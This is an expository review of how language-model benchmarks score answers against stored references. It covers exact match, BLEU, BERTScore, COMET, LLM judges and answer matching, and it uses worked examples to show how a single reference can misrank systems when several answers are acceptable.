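# Reference-answer evaluation and the assumption of one best response

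## What a reference answer does, and when it misleads

Reference-answer evaluation measures how well an AI system performs a task by using a scoring procedure to compare its answers with ones that someone wrote or chose in advance. It is the main way language models are tested. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 81.3% of them used exact matching, which credits an output only if it equals the stored answer, for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 17.1% used a language model as a judge, at least partly. Comparison with a stored answer is cheap and repeatable. It is easy to defend for a question like "What is the capital of France?" but much harder to defend for a summary or a piece of advice, where two very different outputs can be equally good.

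### The parts of an evaluation

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has parts that are common to most evaluations. A dataset supplies the items, each with an input for the system and a target, which the documentation describes as the "ideal answer or grading guidance". A target that is an answer is called the *reference answer*. A scorer evaluates the system's output, called the *candidate answer*, and a metric such as accuracy combines the item scores into a single score. The scorer can be a formula, a suite of software tests, a person or a large language model, which is called an *LLM judge* in this role. Grading guidance is often a *rubric*, a list of criteria to check one by one.

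*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) defines a reference as a text that can count as correct, for instance because a human wrote or checked it, which is a weaker standard than being ideal. Scoring is *reference-based* if it compares the candidate with such a text and *reference-free* if it doesn't. The paper also notes that the same information can often be worded in many ways, none of them necessarily better than the rest. A reference therefore starts out as one correct answer and becomes the only correct one just when a scorer penalises candidates for differing from it.

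A *gold label* is something else, though the two are easy to confuse. A reference answer is something the system could have produced. A gold label is a rating or category that evaluators treat as the truth about an item: this comment is toxic, this essay deserves four out of five. It usually comes from combining several people's ratings, often by majority vote. In plain classification the two coincide, because the system's whole output is a label. They come apart when researchers test an LLM judge. The judge's ratings are then what they score, and human gold labels are what they compare them with. One assumption thus enters at two levels, once as the idea that a question has one best answer and again as the idea that an answer has one right rating. (Some researchers keep the whole distribution of ratings, a *soft label*, instead.)

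The *acceptable set* of an item is all the answers that a competent and fair evaluator would accept. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) gives each prompt such a set, for example a range of reasonable numerical estimates. Reference-based scoring assumes that **the scorer credits exactly the answers in the acceptable set**, and the score is a valid measure of how often a system answers acceptably only if this is true. For it to be true, either the set must have a single member or the scorer must give every other member the same credit as the reference.

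In practice, scoring against a reference answer needs to be accurate only for the answers that systems give. If a good answer would be marked wrong, that does no harm until a system gives it. But every new system changes the set of answers, so a reference answer that caused no errors last year may cause some now.

### Four sources of several good answers

In the simplest case, a reference answer misleads because a correct answer is worded differently. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, measured this effect on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They took answers that matched the reference, changed only the spelling, date format or time format, and ran the official scorer again. Exact match fell from 100% to 33.3%, and a softer score that gives partial credit for shared words fell to 77.2%. The sample was small (the 95% interval for the drop in exact match runs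 from 36 to 92 points) and contained only answers that allow such a change, so 33% is not an estimate for DROP as a whole. Different wording does not always change the verdict. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the variants lowered one measure of similarity to the correct references from 100 to 88.9, but the verdict of correct or incorrect stayed the same because it depends on whether an answer is closer to the correct references than to the incorrect ones.

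*Different solutions to one problem* are a deeper difficulty, since a scorer that recognizes every paraphrase can still miss them. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Name three cities in Europe". If the reference lists Paris, Rome and Berlin, then Lisbon, Oslo and Prague is a different correct answer rather than a paraphrase. The paper's classification therefore separates "equivalent" answers from "alternative-correct" ones and ranks both about level with a verbatim match. The same problem arises with long chains of reasoning. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) scored models' worked solutions to science and mathematics problems against each of several valid solutions, and the same chain of reasoning could receive substantially different scores depending on which solution was the reference.

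Correct answers can also differ because *the question is ambiguous*. The answer to "What is the population of New York?" is somewhat above 8 million for the city and about 20 million for the state. These answers contradict each other only if they are taken as answers to the same question. Asking which New York the user means is also sensible, but a scorer with a single reference number will mark that response wrong. Here, at least, the item's author can often fix the problem by rewriting the question.

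Some questions have several acceptable answers because people hold *different values*, and rewriting the question doesn't remove the disagreement. One example is whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the truth when the family begs the doctor not to. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that people can verify conclusively, or that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of significant parts of the population. When a question has no established correct answer, the acceptable answers are roughly the reasonable ones, and evaluators may want a system to cover them all, to follow one specified view among them, or to match how often people hold each view. Acceptable answers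 are harder to list here than when they differ for other reasons. A careful person could eventually list the ways of writing a date, but listing the reasonable answers to the doctor's question requires first deciding how much support makes a view reasonable, and among whom.

In all four cases, the stored answer is acceptable, but so are others. A wrong reference, by contrast, is outside the acceptable set, and the remedy is to replace it, since adding alternatives leaves the error in place. Such errors are common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. They can also be hard to see in overall accuracy. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong, so that labels for things absent from the picture no longer earned credit. One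 model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because 26% of its original errors became successes (roughly nine images in a hundred) while 13% of its original successes became errors (roughly eight in a hundred).

### Why a ranking can survive a poor reference

A short formula keeps track of these two kinds of mistake. Let *q* be the true share of items on which a system's answer is acceptable. Let *h*, the recognition rate, be the share of its acceptable answers that the scorer credits, and let *f*, the false acceptance rate, be the share of its unacceptable answers that the scorer credits. Then:

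measured score = q·h + (1 − q)·f

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation for LLM judges, building on Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. In the paper's example, the scorer has h = 0.9 and f = 0.3. A system with a true share of 50% scores 60%, which is too high, while a system with a true share of 90% scores 84%, which is too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel exactly at 75%. A strict scorer such as exact match has f close to zero, so its score is close to q·h and can only be too low.

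One can also solve the formula for q, which gives q = (score − f)/(h − f), given a sample of answers on which humans have checked the scorer's verdicts. Lee and colleagues note in a footnote that they assume humans agree, or that some protocol has resolved their disagreements. Where people reasonably disagree, the corrected number estimates how often the system satisfies the protocol.

Now compare two systems, A and B. If the scorer has the same h and the same f for both, the terms that do not depend on q cancel:

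measured gap = (qA − qB)·(h − f)

The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by h − f, so with h = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a true lead of 10 points shows up as 6. The sign stays the same whenever h exceeds f, which only requires the scorer to credit good answers more often than bad ones. An answer key that misses half of all good answers and accepts almost no bad ones gives badly wrong absolute scores, but on average it still ranks the systems correctly. Halving h − f means that an evaluator needs roughly four times as many items to detect the same true difference.

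This is the best defence of imperfect references, and Dorner and Hardt (2024) give it serious support in *Don't Label Twice*. They study how to compare two classifiers that choose between two categories. If each label is right with probability r, independently of the classifiers' errors, then h = r and f = 1 − r, and the expected gap is (2r − 1) times the true one. They prove that, with a large enough budget, an evaluator who wants to find the better classifier should buy one noisy label for each of many items rather than a more reliable majority vote on each of fewer items.

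Label errors also distort comparisons between models less when all the models share them. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the running time and memory use of programs, notes that a wrong label on a program is wrong for every model. In a simulation that corrupted 15% of the running-time labels, the standard deviation of the gap between two models was 0.57 points when the models shared the corrupted labels and 1.52 when each had its own. On a sample of 598 ImageNet-Hard images, accepting corrected classes alongside the original labels also changed the ranking of models little. The best model's accuracy rose by 10.5 points, but only about one pair of models in twenty changed places (Kendall's tau of 0.90 between the old and new rankings).

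### How the ranking reverses

Everything above assumes that the two systems have the same h and the same f. Dorner and Hardt state that their result fails when label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, which they call unusual. Suppose, in their model, that only the better classifier is right on 20% of items and only the worse one on 10%. If the labels are 70% accurate on the larger group and 95% accurate on the smaller, the expected measured gap is 0.4 × 20 − 0.9 × 10, or −1 point, so the worse classifier scores higher on average.

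The word "unusual" may be fair for noisy labels, but it is much less reassuring for tasks with several kinds of good answer, where a single reference can create the same bias even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose each of 100 items has three equally good kinds of answer, and the reference always shows the first kind. System A always gives that kind of answer and is acceptable on 70 items. System B spreads its answers evenly over the three kinds and is acceptable on 90. The scorer credits an acceptable answer only if it is the kind shown in the reference, and it never credits a bad answer, so f = 0. For A, h is 1 and the score is 70. For B, h is one third and the score is 30, so the better system scores 40 points lower.

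| References for each item | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| The first kind only | 70 | 30 |
| The first kind and one other | 70 | 60 |
| All three kinds | 70 | 90 |
| One kind, drawn at random for each item | about 23 | 30 |

Listing all three kinds restores the true scores. Listing two helps but still leaves the wrong system ahead, because B wins only if the scorer recognises more than 70/90, or about 78%, of its acceptable answers. The last row shows that one reference per item is enough to rank the systems correctly, though not to recover their true scores, provided that the references vary in kind from item to item. The ranking goes wrong when whoever wrote the references tends to give the same kind of answer as one of the systems. Adding items of the same sort does not help, since a larger test only measures the wrong gap more precisely.

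Nayeem and Rafiei counted conventions of spelling, dates, times and units in 11 text benchmarks, and American forms made up between 62.4% and 94.4% of those they detected. Under exact match, a system that writes "colour" and puts the day before the month can therefore have a lower h than an equally good system that uses American forms.

A judge that recognizes one model's correct answers more often than another's can reverse their ranking, and this has happened in a real comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge whether two other models' reasoning led to the right option on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was actually more accurate, at 76.6% against 71.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge scored Gemma at 69.9% and Qwen at 82.6%. It had credited about 75% of Gemma's correct answers and 99%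 of Qwen's. The judge saw no answer key, but a reference answer that made one model's correct answers easier to recognize would distort the scores in the same way. Correcting the scores with error rates measured on Qwen alone increased the error, turning Gemma's true lead of 5 points into an estimated deficit of 33. A different correction, which used human-checked answers from each model, got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at about 15 points, three times its true size.

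## Comparing texts by overlap and similarity

Exact match doesn't work for translations or summaries, because even an excellent one almost never repeats the reference word for word. Researchers therefore turned to metrics that give partial credit for what a text shares with the reference. These metrics are still based on the assumption of one best answer, though less strictly, and they can still rank a worse text above a better one.

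### How BLEU counts matches

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed BLEU so that developers of machine translation could score their systems every day, since human evaluations could take months. They based it on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU measures closeness with *n-grams*, sequences of n consecutive words. Its basic quantity is precision, the share of the machine translation's n-grams that also occur in a human reference translation.

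Plain precision is easy to inflate. If the references are "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat", a candidate that repeats "the" seven times has a precision of 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each word's count to the largest number of times the word occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so its count is clipped to two and the precision falls to 2/7. This rule also lets BLEU use several references at once, since it finds the largest count separately for each n-gram.

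BLEU computes clipped precision over the whole test set for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then multiplies the geometric mean of the four values by a *brevity penalty* (BP):

BLEU = BP · (p₁·p₂·p₃·p₄)^(1/4), where BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the total length of the candidates, and r is the total length of the references, using the reference closest in length to the candidate for each sentence. The penalty is needed because a two-word candidate such as "of the" could have perfect precision. Candidates half as long as their references keep e^(−1), or 37%, of their score.

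Precision is usually paired with recall, the share of the reference's words that the candidate contains. Papineni and colleagues avoided recall because they expected a sentence to have several good translations. Given the references "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" contains more of the references' words than any single reference does, but it is a worse translation.

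Counting shared words can score a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose the reference is "The meeting was postponed until Friday". The wrong answer "The meeting was cancelled until Friday" shares five of its six words with the reference, so its unigram (single-word) precision is 5/6. The right answer "They put the meeting off to Friday" shares only "the", "meeting" and "Friday", so it scores 3/7. Adding a second reference, "They moved the meeting to Friday", also matches "they" and "to" and raises the right answer to 5/7, which is still below the wrong one. A third reference would have to contain "put" or "off" to reverse the order. Counting word pairs does not help either, because with both references the wrong answer matches on three of its five pairs and the right answer on two of its six.

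Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU often misjudges single sentences. They claimed only that it matches human judgment on average over a test set, because it treats all systems alike and the references come from translators with different styles. In their own test, BLEU ranked three commercial translation programs and two human translators in the same order as human judges did. The order stayed the same when they kept only one reference per news story, drawn at random from four. They concluded that single references are enough for a large test, provided that they do not all come from the same translator. In the previous section, one randomly chosen kind of reference per item ranked the systems correctly under the same condition. The absolute scores are much less meaningful than the ranking, since the same human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two.

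### From shared words to similar meanings

*ROUGE* (2004) is a family of recall-oriented metrics for summaries. Its n-gram version divides the number of matches by the number of n-grams in the reference, which suits summarization because leaving out something important is a typical fault. In the meeting example, the wrong answer recalls 5/6 of the first reference and the right one 3/6, so the wrong answer still scores higher even with this denominator.

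The next step was to stop requiring identical words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses a language model called BERT to turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. It matches each candidate token to the most similar reference token and averages the similarities to get precision. It then matches each reference token to the most similar candidate token to get recall, and combines the two into their harmonic mean, F1. This is meant to avoid mistakes like the one BLEU makes with the reference "people like foreign cars", where it gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which is closer in meaning.

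However, answers with similar embeddings can differ in meaning. "Postponed" and "cancelled" occur in similar sentences, so a metric that brings "put off" closer to "postponed" may well bring "cancelled" closer too.

COMET (2020) is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations from the source text, the candidate and the reference. Ito and colleagues also describe a variant, COMET-QE, that needs no reference. Training on human ratings considerably improves agreement with raters. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared metrics on systems from the 2022 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. With one reference per sentence, BLEU put 71.5% of pairs of systems in the same order as human raters, BERTScore 77.4% and COMET 82.8%. Even COMET disagreed with the raters on about one pair in six. Learned metrics also need expensive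 human ratings, and Zhang and colleagues warn that they may generalize poorly to new kinds of text.

### When many replies suit one turn

In open conversation, acceptable replies can differ in meaning, which researchers call the *one-to-many problem*. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie and the reference reply turns the idea down in favour of something active. A model's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as reasonable but gets a BLEU score of 0. Even a perfect paraphrase detector would reject it, because it accepts the suggestion and the reference reply declines it.

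Liu and colleagues compared automatic metrics with human ratings on 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical support forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation came with five replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, three from different models and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the analysis kept the 23 whose ratings agreed reasonably well with the others'. On Twitter, the best metric was BLEU restricted to one- and two-word sequences, which had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, while ROUGE had one of 0.12. On Ubuntu, no metric's correlation was distinguishable from zero. Disagreement among the raters does not explain these low correlations, because the ratings of two random halves of the group correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets.

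A reply's length alone affected its BLEU score. Twitter replies whose length differed from the reference's by more than about six words averaged 0.10 on single-word BLEU and the rest averaged 0.17, but humans rated the two groups almost equally (2.57 and 2.66).

With only 100 replies per dataset, these correlations are rough. They also concern individual replies, whereas BLEU's inventors defended only average scores. Averages can mislead too. On Ubuntu, metrics based on older word embeddings showed large, statistically significant differences between some of the dialogue models, even though these metrics had no detectable relation to human ratings. A significant difference in a metric is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a difference in quality.

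### How the style of a reference picks the winner

*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) tested the claim about averages on translation, the task BLEU was designed for. Human translations often keep traces of the source language's word order and vocabulary, a style known as *translationese*. A system that writes more natural German may therefore share fewer n-grams with a German reference than a system that follows the English closely.

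Freitag and colleagues had linguists rewrite the German reference translations from the 2019 WMT English-to-German competition, changing the wording as much as possible while keeping the meaning. They then scored three systems. The first had learned only from pairs of English and German texts. The second added a step that rewrites its output in more natural German (automatic post-editing). The third had also trained on German texts paired with machine translations into English (back-translation).

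| | Paired texts only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

The system that humans rated lowest came first when outputs were scored against the standard reference. Scoring against the paraphrased reference put the systems in the same order as the human ratings, though the gaps were only 0.2 points.

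The same thing happened in the competition. Among the seven submissions that humans rated highest, Facebook's ranked first with humans but sixth by BLEU on the standard reference. On the paraphrased reference, it ranked first by BLEU too. Over all 22 submissions, the rank correlation between BLEU and human ratings (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.72 to 0.79, and on the previous year's submissions it rose from 0.75 to 0.91. The matching n-grams help explain this. The four-token sequence that Facebook's output shared most often with the standard reference was the German for ", he said.", with 28 matches. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

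The paraphrased references ranked systems better than the originals, even though human raters scored the paraphrases slightly lower for accuracy (81.8 against 85.3). Freitag and colleagues suspect that part of the gap in accuracy scores arises because raters find it easier to check a translation that follows the source's word order. When choosing a reference, then, whether its style favours one of the systems can matter more than whether it is the best text available.

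### Adding references

Collecting more references helps BLEU less than one might expect. When Freitag and colleagues scored the 22 submissions against two standard and two paraphrased references together, the correlation was 0.75, lower than with a single paraphrased reference. In the previous section's example, adding every kind of reference restored the right ranking because any match earned full credit. BLEU gives partial credit, and the top submissions scored above 40 against the standard reference but only 13 to 15 against the paraphrase. Outputs in the standard style keep their many matches when paraphrases are added, so BLEU remains biased toward them.

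Pooling can also reward a candidate for combining parts of different references, which matters most when the references are different solutions. Suppose two correct directions to the airport are "Take the train at six" and "Take the bus at seven". Every word and every pair of adjacent words in the candidate "Take the train at seven" appears in one reference or the other, though there may be no such train. Scoring the candidate against each reference separately and keeping the better score reduces this problem, lowering the single-word precision from 1 to 4/5.

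Good answers can differ in wording, solution, reading of an ambiguous question and values. Several human references can in principle cover all four kinds of difference, but in practice they cover only what the writers happened to produce. Four translators will supply many wordings, but four people who share a view on a contested question will all supply that same view. Liu and colleagues thought that word-overlap metrics for dialogue would need too many references to match every reasonable reply.

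Tang and colleagues made references easier to produce with a method called Div-Ref. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite each reference in ten ways, such as by changing the sentence structure, the voice or the level of formality. The candidate's score is its best score against any of the eleven resulting references. On the WMT systems, BLEU's agreement with human raters about which of two systems was better rose from 71.5% to 77.7%, BERTScore's from 77.4% to 82.1% and COMET's from 82.8% to 83.9%. Averaging over the references instead of taking the best match lowered most correlations for individual sentences, some to below their single-reference level. This makes sense because an answer needs to resemble only one good reference, and an average penalizes it for differing from the rest.

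Adding ten paraphrases helped, but using a better metric helped more, since COMET with one reference still beat BLEU with eleven. One of the ten paraphrasing instructions was to change the tense, which can change a sentence's meaning. GPT-3.5 classified 94.6% of the paraphrases as keeping the meaning, and removing the rest made little difference to the results.

The main limitation of Div-Ref's design is that paraphrasing one reference adds wordings but no new solutions or views. Div-Ref could easily reword "The meeting was postponed until Friday" using "put off", but it could not turn a reply that declines the movie into one that accepts it without failing as a paraphrase.

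### Changing what the reference is for

Two other fixes keep human-written references but drop closeness to a whole text as the goal. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown observe in *The Pyramid Method* that summaries with different content can be equally good. In their method, several people summarize the same document, and annotators break the summaries into *content units*, pieces of information matched by meaning rather than wording. A unit's weight is the number of writers who included it. A candidate's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible with that many units.

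Suppose four people summarize a report on an earthquake. All four give its strength, two mention the evacuation, and the other two mention a damaged hospital. If each fact is weighted by the number of people who included it, a summary with the strength and the evacuation scores 4 + 2, and so does one with the strength and the hospital. Both get full marks although they differ in content. Neither BLEU nor a set of paraphrases would guarantee full marks for both.

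The Pyramid method allows for differences in wording and in which content writers select. It is less suited to differences in values, since its weights count how many writers mention something. A point that only one of the four writers includes gets a weight of 1, whether it is trivial or an important minority view, and a good point that nobody included gets no weight. The method also takes a lot of work, because someone has to find the units in the references and then in every candidate.

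For dialogue, *RADE* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the reference as a point of comparison. Annotators saw a conversation and a reference reply that already had a score, then rated a model's reply on the same scale. A neural network learned to predict both scores from the conversation and the two replies. A model's reply can therefore contradict the reference and still score higher. During training, the network also had to generate the reference reply from the conversation, which was intended to teach it the range of replies that would fit.

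On three dialogue datasets, RADE's scores had linear correlations of 0.60, 0.86 and 0.47 with human ratings. The correlations were 0.30, 0.17 and 0.28 for BERTScore, and 0.20, 0.06 and 0.06 for a two-word version of BLEU. Part of RADE's lead comes from training on ratings from the same datasets. A simpler reference-based network with the same training data reached 0.43, 0.41 and 0.31. RADE without the dataset-specific training still scored higher, at 0.47, 0.65 and 0.39, so its design seems to contribute too.

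RADE can recognize new wordings and new replies, including ones that take the conversation in the opposite direction. It depends on human ratings, which cover about 10,000 dialogues in all, although 800 training examples per dataset were enough to beat the other metrics. It also moves the assumption of one best answer to the ratings. The training target is a single score that combines several people's judgments, so where raters disagree about what makes a good reply, the network learns a compromise between them.

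### Overlap metrics in current use

Even so, overlap metrics remain in use. Ito and colleagues found in 2025 that most studies evaluating text generation were still reference-based. In a typical application, *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) uses language models to analyze air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires and recommend policies, and scores generated text against a ground-truth text with BERTScore. DROP's partial-credit score was also still in use in 2026.

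A more surprising use of BLEU is in training. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first checked how often BLEU prefers the same answer as users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. On 889 prompts, always choosing the longer answer agreed with the users 65.1% of the time. BLEU with five model-written references agreed 74.2% of the time, close to the 76.7% of an 8-billion-parameter *reward model*, a neural network trained on human preferences. Agreement depended on the quality of the references. It was over 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 60.9% with one from a very small model, which is worse than choosing by length. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look different.

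This is a much better result than the one for dialogue, and the tasks probably explain much of the difference. Many requests to a chatbot call for particular facts or a particular format, and BLEU has more text to match in a long answer than in a one-line reply. One of the paper's examples asks for the world's population in 2000, and the better answer shares the figure 6.1 with the reference.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, BLEU scores each against the reference, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU, to 45.9 with the reward model, and to 40.0 with training to imitate the references directly. But for a Llama model, imitation did best, with 33.2 against 32.2 for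 BLEU and 31.6 for the reward model.

A reward of this kind compares answers from the same model to the same prompt, so differences in style between systems matter less than on a leaderboard. But if a prompt has three equally good kinds of answer and the reference shows the first, BLEU will tend to reward that kind most, and training will make the model produce it more often. An average benchmark score can rise while this happens, because it does not measure whether the model still gives the other two.

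## Deciding whether a short answer matches the key

Many benchmarks ask for a name, a number or a date, and the stored answers form an *answer key*. Recent language models are good at judging whether a response matches the key, but simple programs do it badly, even though short answers leave little room for style. Even perfect matching leaves a problem, because some questions have several correct short answers.

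### From exact match to lists of accepted answers

Exact match usually ignores capitals and punctuation, but it marks an answer wrong for any other difference. *Token F1*, DROP's partial-credit score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over single words. If the key has "April 21, 2025", the answer "21 April 2025" gets no credit under exact match and full credit under token F1, which ignores word order.

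Nayeem and Rafiei rewrote 12 answers in their audit of DROP, changing the date format in six and the spelling in the other six. The answers with new date formats kept full F1 credit, but those with new spellings lost 45.7 points on average. Word matching gives "grey" no more credit than "green" when the key is "gray". Partial credit is therefore hard to interpret. If the key is "gray wolf", the correct answer "grey wolf" and the wrong answer "gray seal" both score 0.5.

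The choice of rule can matter even more. TruthfulQA's own rule, which compares an answer with both correct and incorrect references, accepted 97% of the 33 TruthfulQA answers that Nayeem and Rafiei rewrote, while exact match accepted none.

One remedy is to list several accepted answers in the key, so that "grey wolf" and "gray wolf" both count. Key writers rarely think of every form, but the forms follow patterns that depend on the type of answer, such as a date or a person's name. In *Return of EM*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) use these patterns to expand the list. They report that a soft version of exact match with the expanded list is about as reliable as scoring by a language model, and it's easier to inspect. But the new entries, like the machine-written paraphrases of reference translations, only restate the answer that the key writer already had in mind.

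### Asking a model whether two answers mean the same

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured the errors caused by string matching across 36 models and 15 benchmarks. They told each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A program then looked for that line and compared the answer with the key, and either step could fail. In mathematics, the program could not find the final answer in over 60% of Llama-3 70B's responses. On questions about a passage, it found every answer from Gemma-3 27B but still underestimated the model's accuracy by 28.7 points, largely because the answers were too wordy to match. In one mathematics example, the key was 45, and the program marked the model wrong because it wrote 45 inside a command that draws a box around it.

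Some models lost more points than others. On multiple-choice questions, string matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points and dropped it about 18 places out of 36, while Gemma-3 4B lost no points and rose about six places. Unequal recognition rates distorted the ranking, and much of this distortion came from formatting.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then trained a small classifier, BERT-as-a-Judge, which takes the question, the candidate answer and the reference and estimates the probability that the candidate is correct. They labeled its roughly one million training examples with a larger language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which they instructed to accept an answer only if it meant the same as the reference in the context of the question. The table gives the share of each scorer's verdicts that matched Nemotron's, averaged over benchmarks.

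| | String matching | BERT-as-a-Judge (0.2 billion parameters) | Gemma-3 (12 billion) | Qwen-3 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 89% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Answers from a passage | 73% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| Mathematics | 87% | 94% | 94% | 95% |

The classifier performs about as well as judges roughly 60 times its size, and it takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor. Using it only when the program can't find a final answer helps little. On passages, agreement rises from 73.0% to 75.2%, so most of the errors there come from comparing answers rather than finding them.

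Whether two answers are equivalent can also depend on the question. "August 1914" and "1914" are equivalent answers to "In which year did the war begin?" but not to "In which month did the war begin?" Without the question, the classifier's agreement on passages falls from 89.2% to 84.2%, though in mathematics it stays the same.

The yardstick here is another model's opinion, which is a good but imperfect substitute for human judgment. Eleven people labelled 3,212 answers and agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of them. If A is a scorer's agreement with Nemotron and ρ is Nemotron's agreement with people, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues estimate the scorer's agreement with people as:

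(2ρ − 1)·A + (1 − ρ)

For passages, this gives about 87% instead of 89%. The formula assumes that the scorer agrees with Nemotron equally often whether or not Nemotron is right. But a classifier trained on Nemotron's labels may have learned some of Nemotron's mistakes. If so, the true figure is lower, and the comparison with the untrained judges slightly favors the classifier.

More importantly, "correct" in this experiment means equivalent to the key. If a question had a second correct answer, Nemotron was instructed to reject it, and the classifier learned to do the same. High agreement shows that the classifier recognises different wordings of one answer, which is mostly what matters on these benchmarks.

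### Free answers and multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions seem to avoid the matching problem, because the system picks a listed option, but a system can score well on them without being able to produce the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) show this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, evidently because correct options look different from wrong ones.

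*Answer matching* is an alternative to multiple choice in which the system sees the question without the options and writes an answer, and a second model decides whether it matches the key. One test used the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark whose answers a program can check by fixed rules. It measured each method's agreement with that program by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance level. Multiple choice reached 0.26, and 85% of its errors were credit for problems that the system could not solve without the options. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek v3 reached 0.98 when it judged answers with the key and 0.72 when it judged them without it.

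On MMLU-Pro and the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, where no program can check the answers, people graded the responses by comparing them with the key. Recent models agreed with these graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Switching from multiple choice to short answers also changed the rankings. Several proprietary chat models moved up, and some open models that did well on multiple choice dropped. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice overall, because systems write longer responses when given options.

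This is strong evidence for answer matching, but only for a selected group of questions. Chandak and colleagues kept the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both annotators considered specific enough to have a single answer without the options. This filter removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and mathematics. Many questions have a single answer only when the options are shown. "Which of these animals is a mammal?", for example, has thousands of right answers without them. Chandak and colleagues say their results don't apply to questions with several correct answers, for which the key would have to list as many of those answers as possible. They also didn't test whether a system could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

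### Questions with more than one reading

A question can also have several answers because it has several readings. The usual way to record this comes from *AmbigQA*, a 2020 benchmark by Min, Michael, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer. Its annotators listed the plausible answers to each question and paired each answer with a rewritten question that specifies the reading. For example, "What is the population of New York?" would become one question about the city and another about the state, each with its own key.

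*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to company reports. For 2023, the answer to "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" is $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. Each of the benchmark's 173 questions has a *default* reading, which a non-expert would supposedly assume, and an *intended* reading, which a hidden note specifies. Wang and colleagues graded the same outputs against both readings. GPT-4o, which could search the report but not ask the user anything, was right on **37.0% of questions by the default reading and 12.1% by the intended one**.

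They conclude that a benchmark with a single key would overstate GPT-4o's competence by a factor of 3.1. I think the direction of this result is more reliable than its size, which depends heavily on how they built the benchmark.

In this test, GPT-4o was not told which reading the user intended. Wang and colleagues had also discarded any question for which a model without the hidden note found the intended reading and its answer in at least two of ten attempts. The 12.1% therefore comes from questions selected to be hard to guess, and it does not measure how often GPT-4o would satisfy real users. GPT-4o gave one of the two recorded answers about 49% of the time. Some of its other answers may also have been defensible, since the median question had four plausible readings.

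A single key rewards answering without asking which reading the user means, and the reason doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose 100 users ask about Meta's operating income, and 70 mean the reading in the key while 30 mean the other one.

| | Users who get the figure they wanted | Score with a single key |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the key's figure | 70 | 100 |
| Asks first, in a test that allows only one turn | none yet | 0 |
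| Asks first, gets a reply and answers correctly | 100 | 70 |

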